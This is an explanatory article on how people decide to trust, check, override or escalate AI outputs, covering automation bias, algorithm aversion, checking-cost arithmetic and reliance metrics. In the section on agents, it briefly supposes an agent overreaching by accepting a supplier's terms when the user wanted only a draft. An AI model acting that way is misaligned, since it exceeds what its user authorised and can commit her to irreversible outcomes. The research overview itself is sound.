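# How users judge when to trust, override or escalate AI outputs, and what this means for safety

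## What does it mean to rely on, override or escalate an AI output?

Anyone who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide what to do with its outputs, such as an answer from a chat assistant, a risk score on a doctor's screen or an email the system is about to send. Some outputs are wrong but can look exactly like correct ones. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms decades before chat assistants existed, and much of today's vocabulary comes from their work.

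Suppose an employee who buys software for her company has received a forty-page contract from a supplier and asked an AI assistant for a one-page summary. According to the summary, the contract renews every year unless the company gives 30 days' notice. She doesn't yet know that the real notice period, on page 31, is 90 days.

She can accept the summary and put the 30-day deadline in her calendar. She can check it by opening the contract at the renewal clause. She can override it, which means replacing, changing or stopping what the AI system proposes or does. For example, she might correct the figure, drop the summary and read the contract herself, or stop the assistant if it is also copying its figures into the company's contract register. Or she can escalate, which means passing the output or the problem to someone with more knowledge or authority, here the company's lawyer. A check may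 lead to an override, or leave her unsure enough to call the lawyer. Checking, overriding and escalating also take time, and the summary would save her none if she read all forty pages anyway.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI output. A colleague could observe it by seeing whether the user entered the 30-day deadline. Trust is an attitude that may lie behind this behaviour. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that drew on research about trust between people, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable.

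Lee and See treat trust as part of a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Other factors can intervene. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill also matter. An employee might distrust an AI summary of a contract and use it anyway because her meeting starts in five minutes, or trust it and still read the contract because company rules require it. A survey of how much people trust a system is therefore weak evidence of how they use it. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance also comes in degrees, but treat it as on or off for simplicity. The employee may, for example, take the price from the summary and read the renewal clause herself.

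### The four cases

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images), set out the four combinations in a grid, which looks like this with the names slightly adapted:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
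|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct reliance on the AI) | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (correct self-reliance) |

Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, as the employee does if she enters the 30-day deadline. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one, and researchers have built formal measures on these two cases. Rejecting a wrong output doesn't guarantee a good result, since she might change "30 days" to "60" and still be wrong.

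The grid fits generative AI less well than it fits an alarm. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies assume a known right answer and an output that is wholly right or wholly wrong. A contract summary, however, may contain nineteen correct statements and one wrong one. They also use Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. Suppose a person answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time and an AI system does so 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the system, but this is one of the rare cases in which it is wrong. Her reliance was inappropriate judged by its outcome but appropriate judged by its strategy, because she had every reason to expect the system to do better than she would. The grid is therefore useful for counting errors afterwards, but it is a poor way to judge whether someone acted sensibly,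 since she had to decide before anyone knew the answer.

### Calibration

Judging by strategy requires some idea of how often the system is right. Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is for the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The right amount of trust therefore depends on the system, and even near-total trust can be well calibrated, as it is for a pocket calculator.

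How much people trust automation may be a poor guide to how well they notice its failures. Lee and See report a study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people whom a questionnaire had rated high or low on complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

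The words "on the task at hand" also matter, because an assistant may be dependable on prices and poor at clauses that refer to other clauses. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that follows such differences between functions or over time. A user can trust the tool the right amount overall and still badly misjudge how reliable it is on the renewal clause.

Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones in individual cases. Suppose the assistant gives the correct notice period for 90 out of 100 contracts, and two employees each accept 90 of its answers. The first rejects exactly the ten wrong answers. The second rejects ten at random, so on average she accepts nine wrong answers and rejects nine right ones. Both accept answers at a rate that matches the assistant's reliability, but the first makes no errors and the second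 makes eighteen. The second would have made only ten errors if she had accepted every answer.

### Older ideas about people and automation

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways in which people's dealings with automation go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. These often arise because designers ignore how rare the problem is. If 10 contracts in 1,000 contain a dangerous clause, and a tool flags all ten but also 5% of the harmless contracts, about 50 of its 60 or so flags are false, so a user has some reason to learn to ignore them. The third, abuse, occurs when designers automate functions, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. Today those designers would work for the developer,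 which builds the AI system (EU law calls it the "provider"), and the managers for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

Lee and See give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

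Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system over contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary information, as when the employee follows the 30-day figure with the contract open beside her. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when the summary leaves out a penalty clause and she never looks for one. An omission error fits the four-cell table only if we count silence as an output, meaning roughly "nothing to see here".

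In the first of these studies, Skitka had 80 undergraduates use a simplified flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aid also gave six directives that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

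The aid was still useful. Participants who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it. They underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82% when it was 94%. In Lee and See's terms, they distrusted the aid but still overrelied on it. Trusting it even less would hardly have helped people who were not looking at the gauges. The participants were students on a simulator, so the percentages do not carry over to pilots or lawyers, but the gap between attitude and behaviour is hard to dismiss.

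Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to choose a human's judgement over that of a better algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the basic experiment, participants played an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts for 15 students, with the true result shown after each. Others made their own forecasts with the same feedback, did both, or did neither. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

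Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in a second task about airline traffic. Yet in all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to bet on it. Of the participants who saw both the model and the human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants bet on it less often than those who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that difference could have been chance. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the larger human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Reluctance to use the model may also lead to worse forecasts outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms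 for forecasting; the firms that did made fewer errors.

Experiments have found both that people follow machines too readily and that they abandon them too quickly, but the experiments tested different decisions. Skitka's participants were busy and had to respond within seconds. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues chose once between forecasters, without time pressure, after a run of feedback and before seeing the forecasts they were betting on. That choice is closer to deciding whether to adopt a tool than to deciding whether to believe its latest answer, and a person could well err in opposite directions on the two decisions.

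Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and, when it fails, to take over or call a more experienced operator. Here, taking over is override and calling someone is escalation. Automation makes both harder. Skills fade without practice, so a once experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time she has to step in, when something has already gone wrong. The supervisor she calls has the same problem if he has not been practising either. Monitoring is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

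Bainbridge points out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to verify that it is working well. If the computer decides faster, and on more factors, than a human can, nobody can follow it in real time. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The employee with the summary has an easier task, because the contract doesn't change while she checks it and finding one clause is much easier than summarising forty pages.

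### Answers, recommendations and actions

She loses some of that advantage as the system does more. When the assistant answers a question about the notice period, nothing happens until she acts. When it recommends asking the supplier for a shorter one, it has also chosen the course of action, but she still has to write to the supplier. An agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages as well as giving answers, can write to the supplier itself.

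Many agents issue a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. This lets her decide before the agent acts, though she can become less attentive when there are many requests (approval fatigue). Without a prompt, she may learn of the message only after the supplier has read it. An agent can also overreach, or go beyond what its user asked for, such as by accepting the supplier's terms when she wanted only a draft reply. The four-cell table is designed for outputs that the user judges before they take effect, so it doesn't fit some agent actions.

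Bainbridge argued that the right way to shut down an industrial process depends partly on how quickly it can fail. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should stop automatically. If it can safely run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that cannot just stop. The same questions apply to agents. The employee can delete a draft and perhaps restore an overwritten register from a backup, but she can't unsend the company's acceptance of a contract. Halting an agent can also be unsafe, for example when it has moved only half the records from one system to another.

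### An objection to calibrated trust

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibration too far. Part of their complaint is that studies measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for instance by counting how often a user agrees with the AI system and follows it, although the two concepts are different. A typical experiment varies how trustworthy the system is and records how much people rely on it. Counting agreements is a problem because it gives the same score to the two employees who each accepted 90 answers.

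The deeper complaint is that calibration assumes that somebody knows which outputs are correct, that the standard of correctness stays fixed even though talking to an AI system may change what a user wants, and that the options and goals are settled beforehand. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in foggy weather. A decision tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, and it is right. But the path has no shelter from the storm, and the hiker slips and is hurt. Her trust matched the tool's reliability in judging length, but calibration cannot address whether length was the right question or whether she should have waited for the fog to lift.

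Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the decision-maker can list the options and possible outcomes. In a large-world problem, the goals themselves may be unclear and some possibilities unknowable. In such problems, relying on an AI system is one strategy among several, alongside following a rule or taking small steps. Guo and colleagues have proposed a framework for calibration based on statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol object that it assumes known utilities and an optimal benchmark, so it applies only once the problem has been defined.

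Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment showing that people decide better under another approach. They also accept that calibration is valuable for well-defined problems, and much everyday use consists of such problems. Whether the company should sign with this supplier is a large-world question, and calibrated trust in the assistant won't settle it. But the notice period is a well-defined question with an answer on page 31, so the employee's trust in that part of the summary can be compared with the assistant's record on such clauses.

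## When should a user accept, check, override or escalate, and how is the judgement measured?

Suppose the assistant has gotten 2% of renewal clauses wrong in the past. To decide whether to open the contract at page 31, the employee also has to consider what a wrong notice period would cost the company, how likely she is to spot the error if she looks, and how long checking would take.

### The checking rule

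Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss if she uses a wrong output, d the chance that checking finds the error, and c the cost of checking. If she accepts the output unchecked, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c and still suffers the loss when the output is wrong and she misses the error, so her expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

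**p × L × d > c**

The left side is the expected loss that checking would prevent. Suppose p is 0.02, an unwanted renewal would cost £5,000, she would find the error 70% of the time, and the check takes £20 worth of her time. Then 0.02 × £5,000 × 0.7 = £70, which exceeds £20, so she should check. With the other figures unchanged, she could stop checking if the loss fell below about £1,430 or the error rate below about 0.6%.

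The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. A second reading that cost another £20 and raised d from 0.7 to 0.85 wouldn't be worth doing, because it would prevent only £15 of expected loss.

An error that the employee finds still has to be corrected, which takes time and can fail. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and verify the result. The paper's condition for verifying has the same form as the rule above, but the value of a detected error is the worker's chance of then getting the task right times what success is worth, minus the cost of redoing the task. If the employee corrects 90% of the errors she finds and each attempt takes £50 of her time, L falls to £4,450 and checking prevents about £62. The rule also leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that the company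 can absorb an occasional £5,000 loss, so it is a poor guide when a single loss would bankrupt the company.

If the check turns up the words "90 days" on page 31, she should override the summary. Disagreement alone is a weaker reason to override. Suppose the question is whether the contract renews automatically, the assistant is right 98% of the time, and the employee, working from memory, is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 11.6% of contracts, and the assistant will be right in about 84% of those disagreements, so she shouldn't override it from memory alone. But if she has read the clause, and reading it makes her right 99.5% of the time, she will be right in about 80% of the disagreements.

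### When to escalate

Asking the lawyer is a check with a higher d and a higher c. Suppose he would find 95% of errors, and his time and the delay would cost £150. On this contract he would prevent £95 of expected loss, which is less than the £150 cost, so the employee should check the clause herself. Going straight to him makes sense when the additional loss he would prevent, p × L × (0.95 − 0.7), exceeds the additional cost of £130. With a 2% error rate, that happens when L is above £26,000.

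Her check also changes the value of asking the lawyer. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls from 2% to about 0.6%, and his review would prevent only about £29 of expected loss. If she finds a clause that seems to contradict the summary and now puts the chance of an error at 30%, his review would prevent £1,425. The cost of escalating should include the lawyer's limited attention.

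*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a more general version of this choice, for AI systems that solve reasoning problems. A check that uses few resources scores each answer, and the system then accepts the answer, rejects it or runs a stronger check that uses more. The aim is to minimise the number of strong checks plus separate penalties for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. At each score, the best action is the one with the lowest expected total.

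Suppose an AI assistant tells an employee that a contract is safe to sign. Signing a bad contract costs £5,000, turning down a good one costs £400, and asking a lawyer costs £150. The employee should sign if the chance that the contract is bad is below 3%, turn it down if the chance is above 62.5%, and ask the lawyer in between. These thresholds assume that the lawyer never makes a mistake. If the lawyer is sometimes wrong, the range in which the employee should ask is narrower.

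### Actions that cannot be undone

Under the simple rule, a check's value grows without limit as the loss grows, but only because the rule assumes that the user will go ahead unless she finds an error. When the action is irreversible, she can also decide not to act at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses this case for AI agents that act on stored information, and proves that an imperfect check is worth doing only in a middle range of stakes.

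Suppose an AI agent is about to accept a supplier's terms on a company's behalf, and there is a 2% chance that accepting is a mistake. Holding the agent back would cost £200. The employee overseeing it can first run a £20 check that gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not there is a mistake. A clean result lowers the chance of a mistake to about 0.23%. If a mistake would cost £100,000, the expected loss is still £226, more than the cost of holding back. She should therefore hold the agent back whatever the check shows, so the check is pointless. It is also pointless if a mistake would cost only £1,000. A failed check raises the chance of a mistake to about 15.5%, but the expected loss is then only £155, so she should let the agent proceed anyway.

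Once the £20 is added, the check is worth making when a mistake would cost between £2,400 and £78,400. She should let the agent act if a mistake would cost less than that, and stop the agent or find a better check if it would cost more. A perfect check has no upper limit on the cost of a mistake, provided that the check costs less than £196, which is the £200 cost of holding back times the 98% chance that the action is fine.

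For a reversible action, L is only the effort of undoing it plus any harm done before someone notices, and she can often check afterwards. A wrong entry in the contract register may take only a few minutes to correct. But if she doesn't discover it until the notice period has passed, correcting the entry no longer undoes the harm.

### What the user has to know

The employee can estimate c from how long past checks took. She may have a rough idea of L, but its size depends on whose loss is counted. Huang and colleagues assume that workers weigh their own gains and losses, which differ from their institution's. If a missed deadline costs the company £5,000 but costs the employee only the equivalent of £1,000 in embarrassment and extra work, checking prevents £14 of her own expected loss and takes £20 of her time. She will skip the check even though the company would want her to do it, and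 even if she is neither biased nor mistaken about the assistant. In Huang and colleagues' model, a slight difference in how well two workers verify can lead one to verify and the other to accept everything. This result is theoretical, and they report no experiment that tests it.

The error rate, p, is hard to estimate. If a team thoroughly checks 100 summaries and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, checking our £5,000 contract would prevent £105 of loss on average, so a hundred clean summaries are not enough to justify skipping the check. If the employee underestimates p, believing it is 0.5% when it is actually 2%, she will calculate that checking prevents £17.50 of loss, skip the check, and give up an average net gain of £50 per contract.

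She also can't learn much about the output in front of her from an average error rate. The assistant's stated confidence might help, but only if she knows how it relates to the assistant's errors. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which models when to pay for human labels on top of AI ones, assumes that the user knows how often the AI system gives each possible report when the true answer is yes and when it is no. Its example is a system that judges a piece of code correct with 99% confidence. To see why both figures matter, suppose that 90% of the code is correct, and that the system gives this report for 80% of the correct pieces and 40% of the faulty ones. About 5% of the pieces with a "99%" report would then be faulty, rather than the 1% that the report implies. The paper presents its assumption as a useful benchmark, but few people who use a chat assistant at work have such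 figures.

The detection rate, d, is usually the least known of the four, because an error that nobody catches goes unrecorded until it does damage. Huang and colleagues show how one might estimate it, using data on a clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI system alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI system in 39.5%, taking about a third less time than when working alone. In their model, these figures imply that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI system's errors. At that rate, the contract check would prevent £9.30 of losses and would not be worth its £20 cost. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, so the estimate could easily be far off. Huang and colleagues offer it as an illustration of the method.

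### Error rates and override rates

Researchers and managers can use two error rates to measure how well people make these decisions. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Both require someone to establish which outputs were wrong. The override rate, the share of all outputs that users override, doesn't require this, so it is much easier to collect from a system's logs.

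It is also much less informative, because the two employees who each accepted 90 of the assistant's 100 answers have the same override rate, although one overrode the ten wrong answers and the other overrode ten at random. The table compares them with a third employee who accepted everything, and assumes that overriding a wrong answer corrects it.

| | Overrides on target | Overrides at random (on average) | Accepts everything |
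|---|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| **Overreliance rate** | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| **Underreliance rate** | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| **Wrong decisions** | 0 | 18 | 10 |

A manager who sees only the first row can't tell the best employee from the worst. She might reprimand the third employee for rubber-stamping, although the third makes fewer wrong decisions than the second.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judges can override it and often do. Angelova and colleagues asked whether each judge's decisions led to more or less of this misconduct than the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants.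 Holding the release rate fixed keeps a judge from looking less accurate just for preferring to release more people.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. These more skilled judges overrode it about as often as the others, at similar levels of predicted risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone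 on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw comparable defendants. The percentages depend on that extrapolation, although several alternative methods gave similar results. Override rates can also be informative. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires. But a manager needs outcome data to find out whether that pattern holds in her own organisation.

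### Switching, and what counts as overreliance

In many experiments, people give an answer, see the AI system's advice and can then revise their answer. Researchers can then compute a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the initial gap. Someone who estimates a repair at £100, sees advice of £200 and settles on £150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Both measure how much the advice influenced people, but not whether that influence was warranted.

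*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found no agreed way to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance, and only eight measured underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight reported how often they switched.

The studies also differ in what they mean by appropriate reliance. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which sorts cases as the four-cell table does. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view. This considers only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. It has two measures: how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right stuck to their answer despite wrong advice. Two studies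 take the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. As a result, the same sequence of events can get three different labels:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
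| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The term "beneficial overreliance" makes sense only if overreliance means something other than accepting a wrong output. Even studies that define overreliance the same way can divide by different totals, so comparing their figures requires checking the denominator first. The formula in Raees and Papangelis counts the cases in which advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, and divides them by all initial disagreements. Suppose a person first disagrees with the system 20 times, and in five of these cases abandons a right answer for wrong advice. By that formula, her overreliance is 25%. But if the system was wrong ten times in all, and she also accepted three wrong outputs that matched her own first answer, then she accepted eight of the ten wrong outputs, a rate of 80%.

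Twenty of the 22 experiments used crowdworkers or other lay participants, and 20 had people answer before they saw the advice. Measures of switching need that first answer. But the employee asked for a summary so that she wouldn't have to read the contract, so she has no first answer to switch from.

### Separating too much reliance from badly placed reliance

The usual definitions can also mislead researchers. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person accepts all its outputs except five that were right. She makes 75 correct decisions and 25 errors. Twenty of those errors are accepted wrong outputs, so she appears mainly to overrely, but she would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting everything.

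To resolve such contradictions, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows the AI system from how well she chooses when to follow it. The person must record her own recommendation before she sees the system's, and the framework treats her final decision as a choice between the two. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the system. Cases of agreement don't count, because nobody can tell whose recommendation she followed.

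Suppose the employee and the assistant disagree about a yes-or-no question on 100 contracts, so exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 80% of the 60 contracts with standard clauses, and the employee is right on 80% of the 40 contracts with clauses that refer to other clauses. Each correct decision earns one point.

First, Guo and colleagues calculate a rational baseline, which is the higher of the scores from always following the AI system and always following the person. Always following the assistant earns 48 + 8 = 56 points and always following the employee earns 44, so the baseline is 56.

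The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the assistant and the employee are to be right on each kind of case. She follows the assistant on the standard clauses and the employee on the others, and earns 48 + 32 = 80 points. Her reliance level of 60% is the appropriate one. Combining the two can add at most 24 points, raising the score from 56 to 80.

Suppose the employee follows the assistant in 70 of the disagreements, 50 on standard clauses and 20 on the others. She earns 42 points on the standard clauses and 20 on the others, for a total of 62. The third step is to calculate what the ideal decision-maker would earn if she also had to follow the assistant exactly 70 times. She would follow it on all 60 standard clauses and on ten of the others, which earns 48 + 2 + 24 = 74 points.

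| | Points | Share of the possible 24-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational benchmark** | 80 | |
| **Benchmark held to 70% reliance** | 74 | Reliance loss: 6 points, or 25% |
| **The employee's actual score** | 62 | Discrimination loss: 12 points, or 50% |
| **Rational baseline** | 56 | Gain achieved: 6 points, or 25% |

Reliance loss is the number of points she loses by following the assistant too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the number she loses by following it on the wrong cases. Measuring both in points is important because a gap in reliance levels may barely change her score. If she and the assistant were equally likely to be right on every contract, she would earn the same score at any reliance level.

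Telling the employee to trust the assistant less would not by itself recover the six points of reliance loss. If she stopped relying on it in ten of the 70 cases, chosen at random, about seven would be standard clauses, where the assistant is usually right, and her score would fall from 62 to about 59. She can recover the points only if she also gets better at choosing when to rely on it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

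Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved decisions when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so an explanation that lowered trust in all of the system's advice would not have addressed the main problem. In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions,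 so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI did better together than the AI alone.

The ideal decision-maker has to know the chance that each side is right on a given case, which is hard to estimate when almost every case is unique and there is no record of similar ones. Guo and colleagues mainly treated the observed results as the true probabilities. This gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more conservative method that groups similar cases. The framework also allows only two choices, so it doesn't cover an employee who combines the assistant's answer with her own or calls the lawyer.

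### Measuring reliance on language models

With chat assistants, it may be unclear what counts as accepting an output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people use large language models over many turns, take only some parts of an answer, and make requests that have no agreed right answer. An answer may also include arguments for each of two options. If a user is persuaded by the argument for the first but picks the second, it is hard to say whether she relied on the model.

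Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance at several points and levels of detail. Researchers could track how much of a model's text remains in the user's final draft, sentence by sentence, or whether an early suggestion shapes her later decisions. These measures would capture how much of the output she used but not how carefully, since an employee who verifies every line of a summary and changes nothing would look the same as one who pastes it in unread. They therefore also suggest recording whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions.

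A second proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome, if necessary weeks later. Under one suggested definition, overreliance is relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. This lets researchers study career advice, which has no answer key. But it also counts bad luck as overreliance, such as when someone follows sensible interview advice and loses the job to a stronger candidate. Comparing users with similar people who didn't use the model would help, but would require a much larger study.

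For tasks that have right answers, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors to measure how often people rely on outputs that researchers know to be wrong. They have not yet tested their proposals, but a company could try this one on a small scale. If it put 50 wrong notice periods into its staff's summaries and the staff caught 20, it would have an overreliance rate of 60% and, for those who checked, a first estimate of d. The estimate would depend on how obvious the planted errors were, since a notice period of 900 days is much easier to catch than one of 30.

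## How do people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer?

Researchers have measured how often members of the public accept wrong answers from a chat assistant by planting errors in its answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They used seven such puzzles, adapted from a reworded version that people are less likely to recognise.

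### Following right and wrong advice

Some participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while they worked on each puzzle. They could ignore it, ask it anything and submit whatever answer they liked. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident rationale. The model's age matters little because they controlled its answers.

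The first study took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 238 had the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, an underreliance rate of about 7% and an overreliance rate of about 80%. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones.

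The 80% figure overstates the harm the assistant did, because its wrong answers were the obvious ones, which many participants would have given anyway. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the assistant available, people got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by about 25.

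Participants with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 for those working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

Shaw and Nave pooled all their studies, for a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. (The samples they report for the separate studies, including a small online repeat of the first, add up to three more people.) When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the other 7.1% of cases.

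### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second study, 485 people did similar puzzles, about half of them with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the assistant, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, participants who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3% right when the assistant was right, far more than people got without it and with unlimited time. When the assistant was wrong, they got 12.1% right. These participants chose to use the assistant, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their scores.

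The third study had 450 participants. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. The money and feedback seem to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because if they had only become more suspicious of the assistant, they would have followed fewer of its right answers.

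The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants in the third study got right. The first column is the least precise because it comes from only one puzzle per person.

| | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Money and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Shaw and Nave's study, participants who received money and feedback did better in every column. But wrong advice lowered their scores more, by about 19 points compared with 12 in the control group, because they were much better at solving the puzzles alone. Shaw and Nave gave people money and feedback together, so we can't tell from this study which of the two mattered.

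### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Their pooled analysis classes people who followed a wrong answer as surrendering, and people who rejected it and solved the puzzle as offloading. Shaw and Nave are therefore inferring how people thought from what they answered. Someone who carefully read a faulty rationale and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, while someone who accepted a right answer without reading it wouldn't appear in the analysis.

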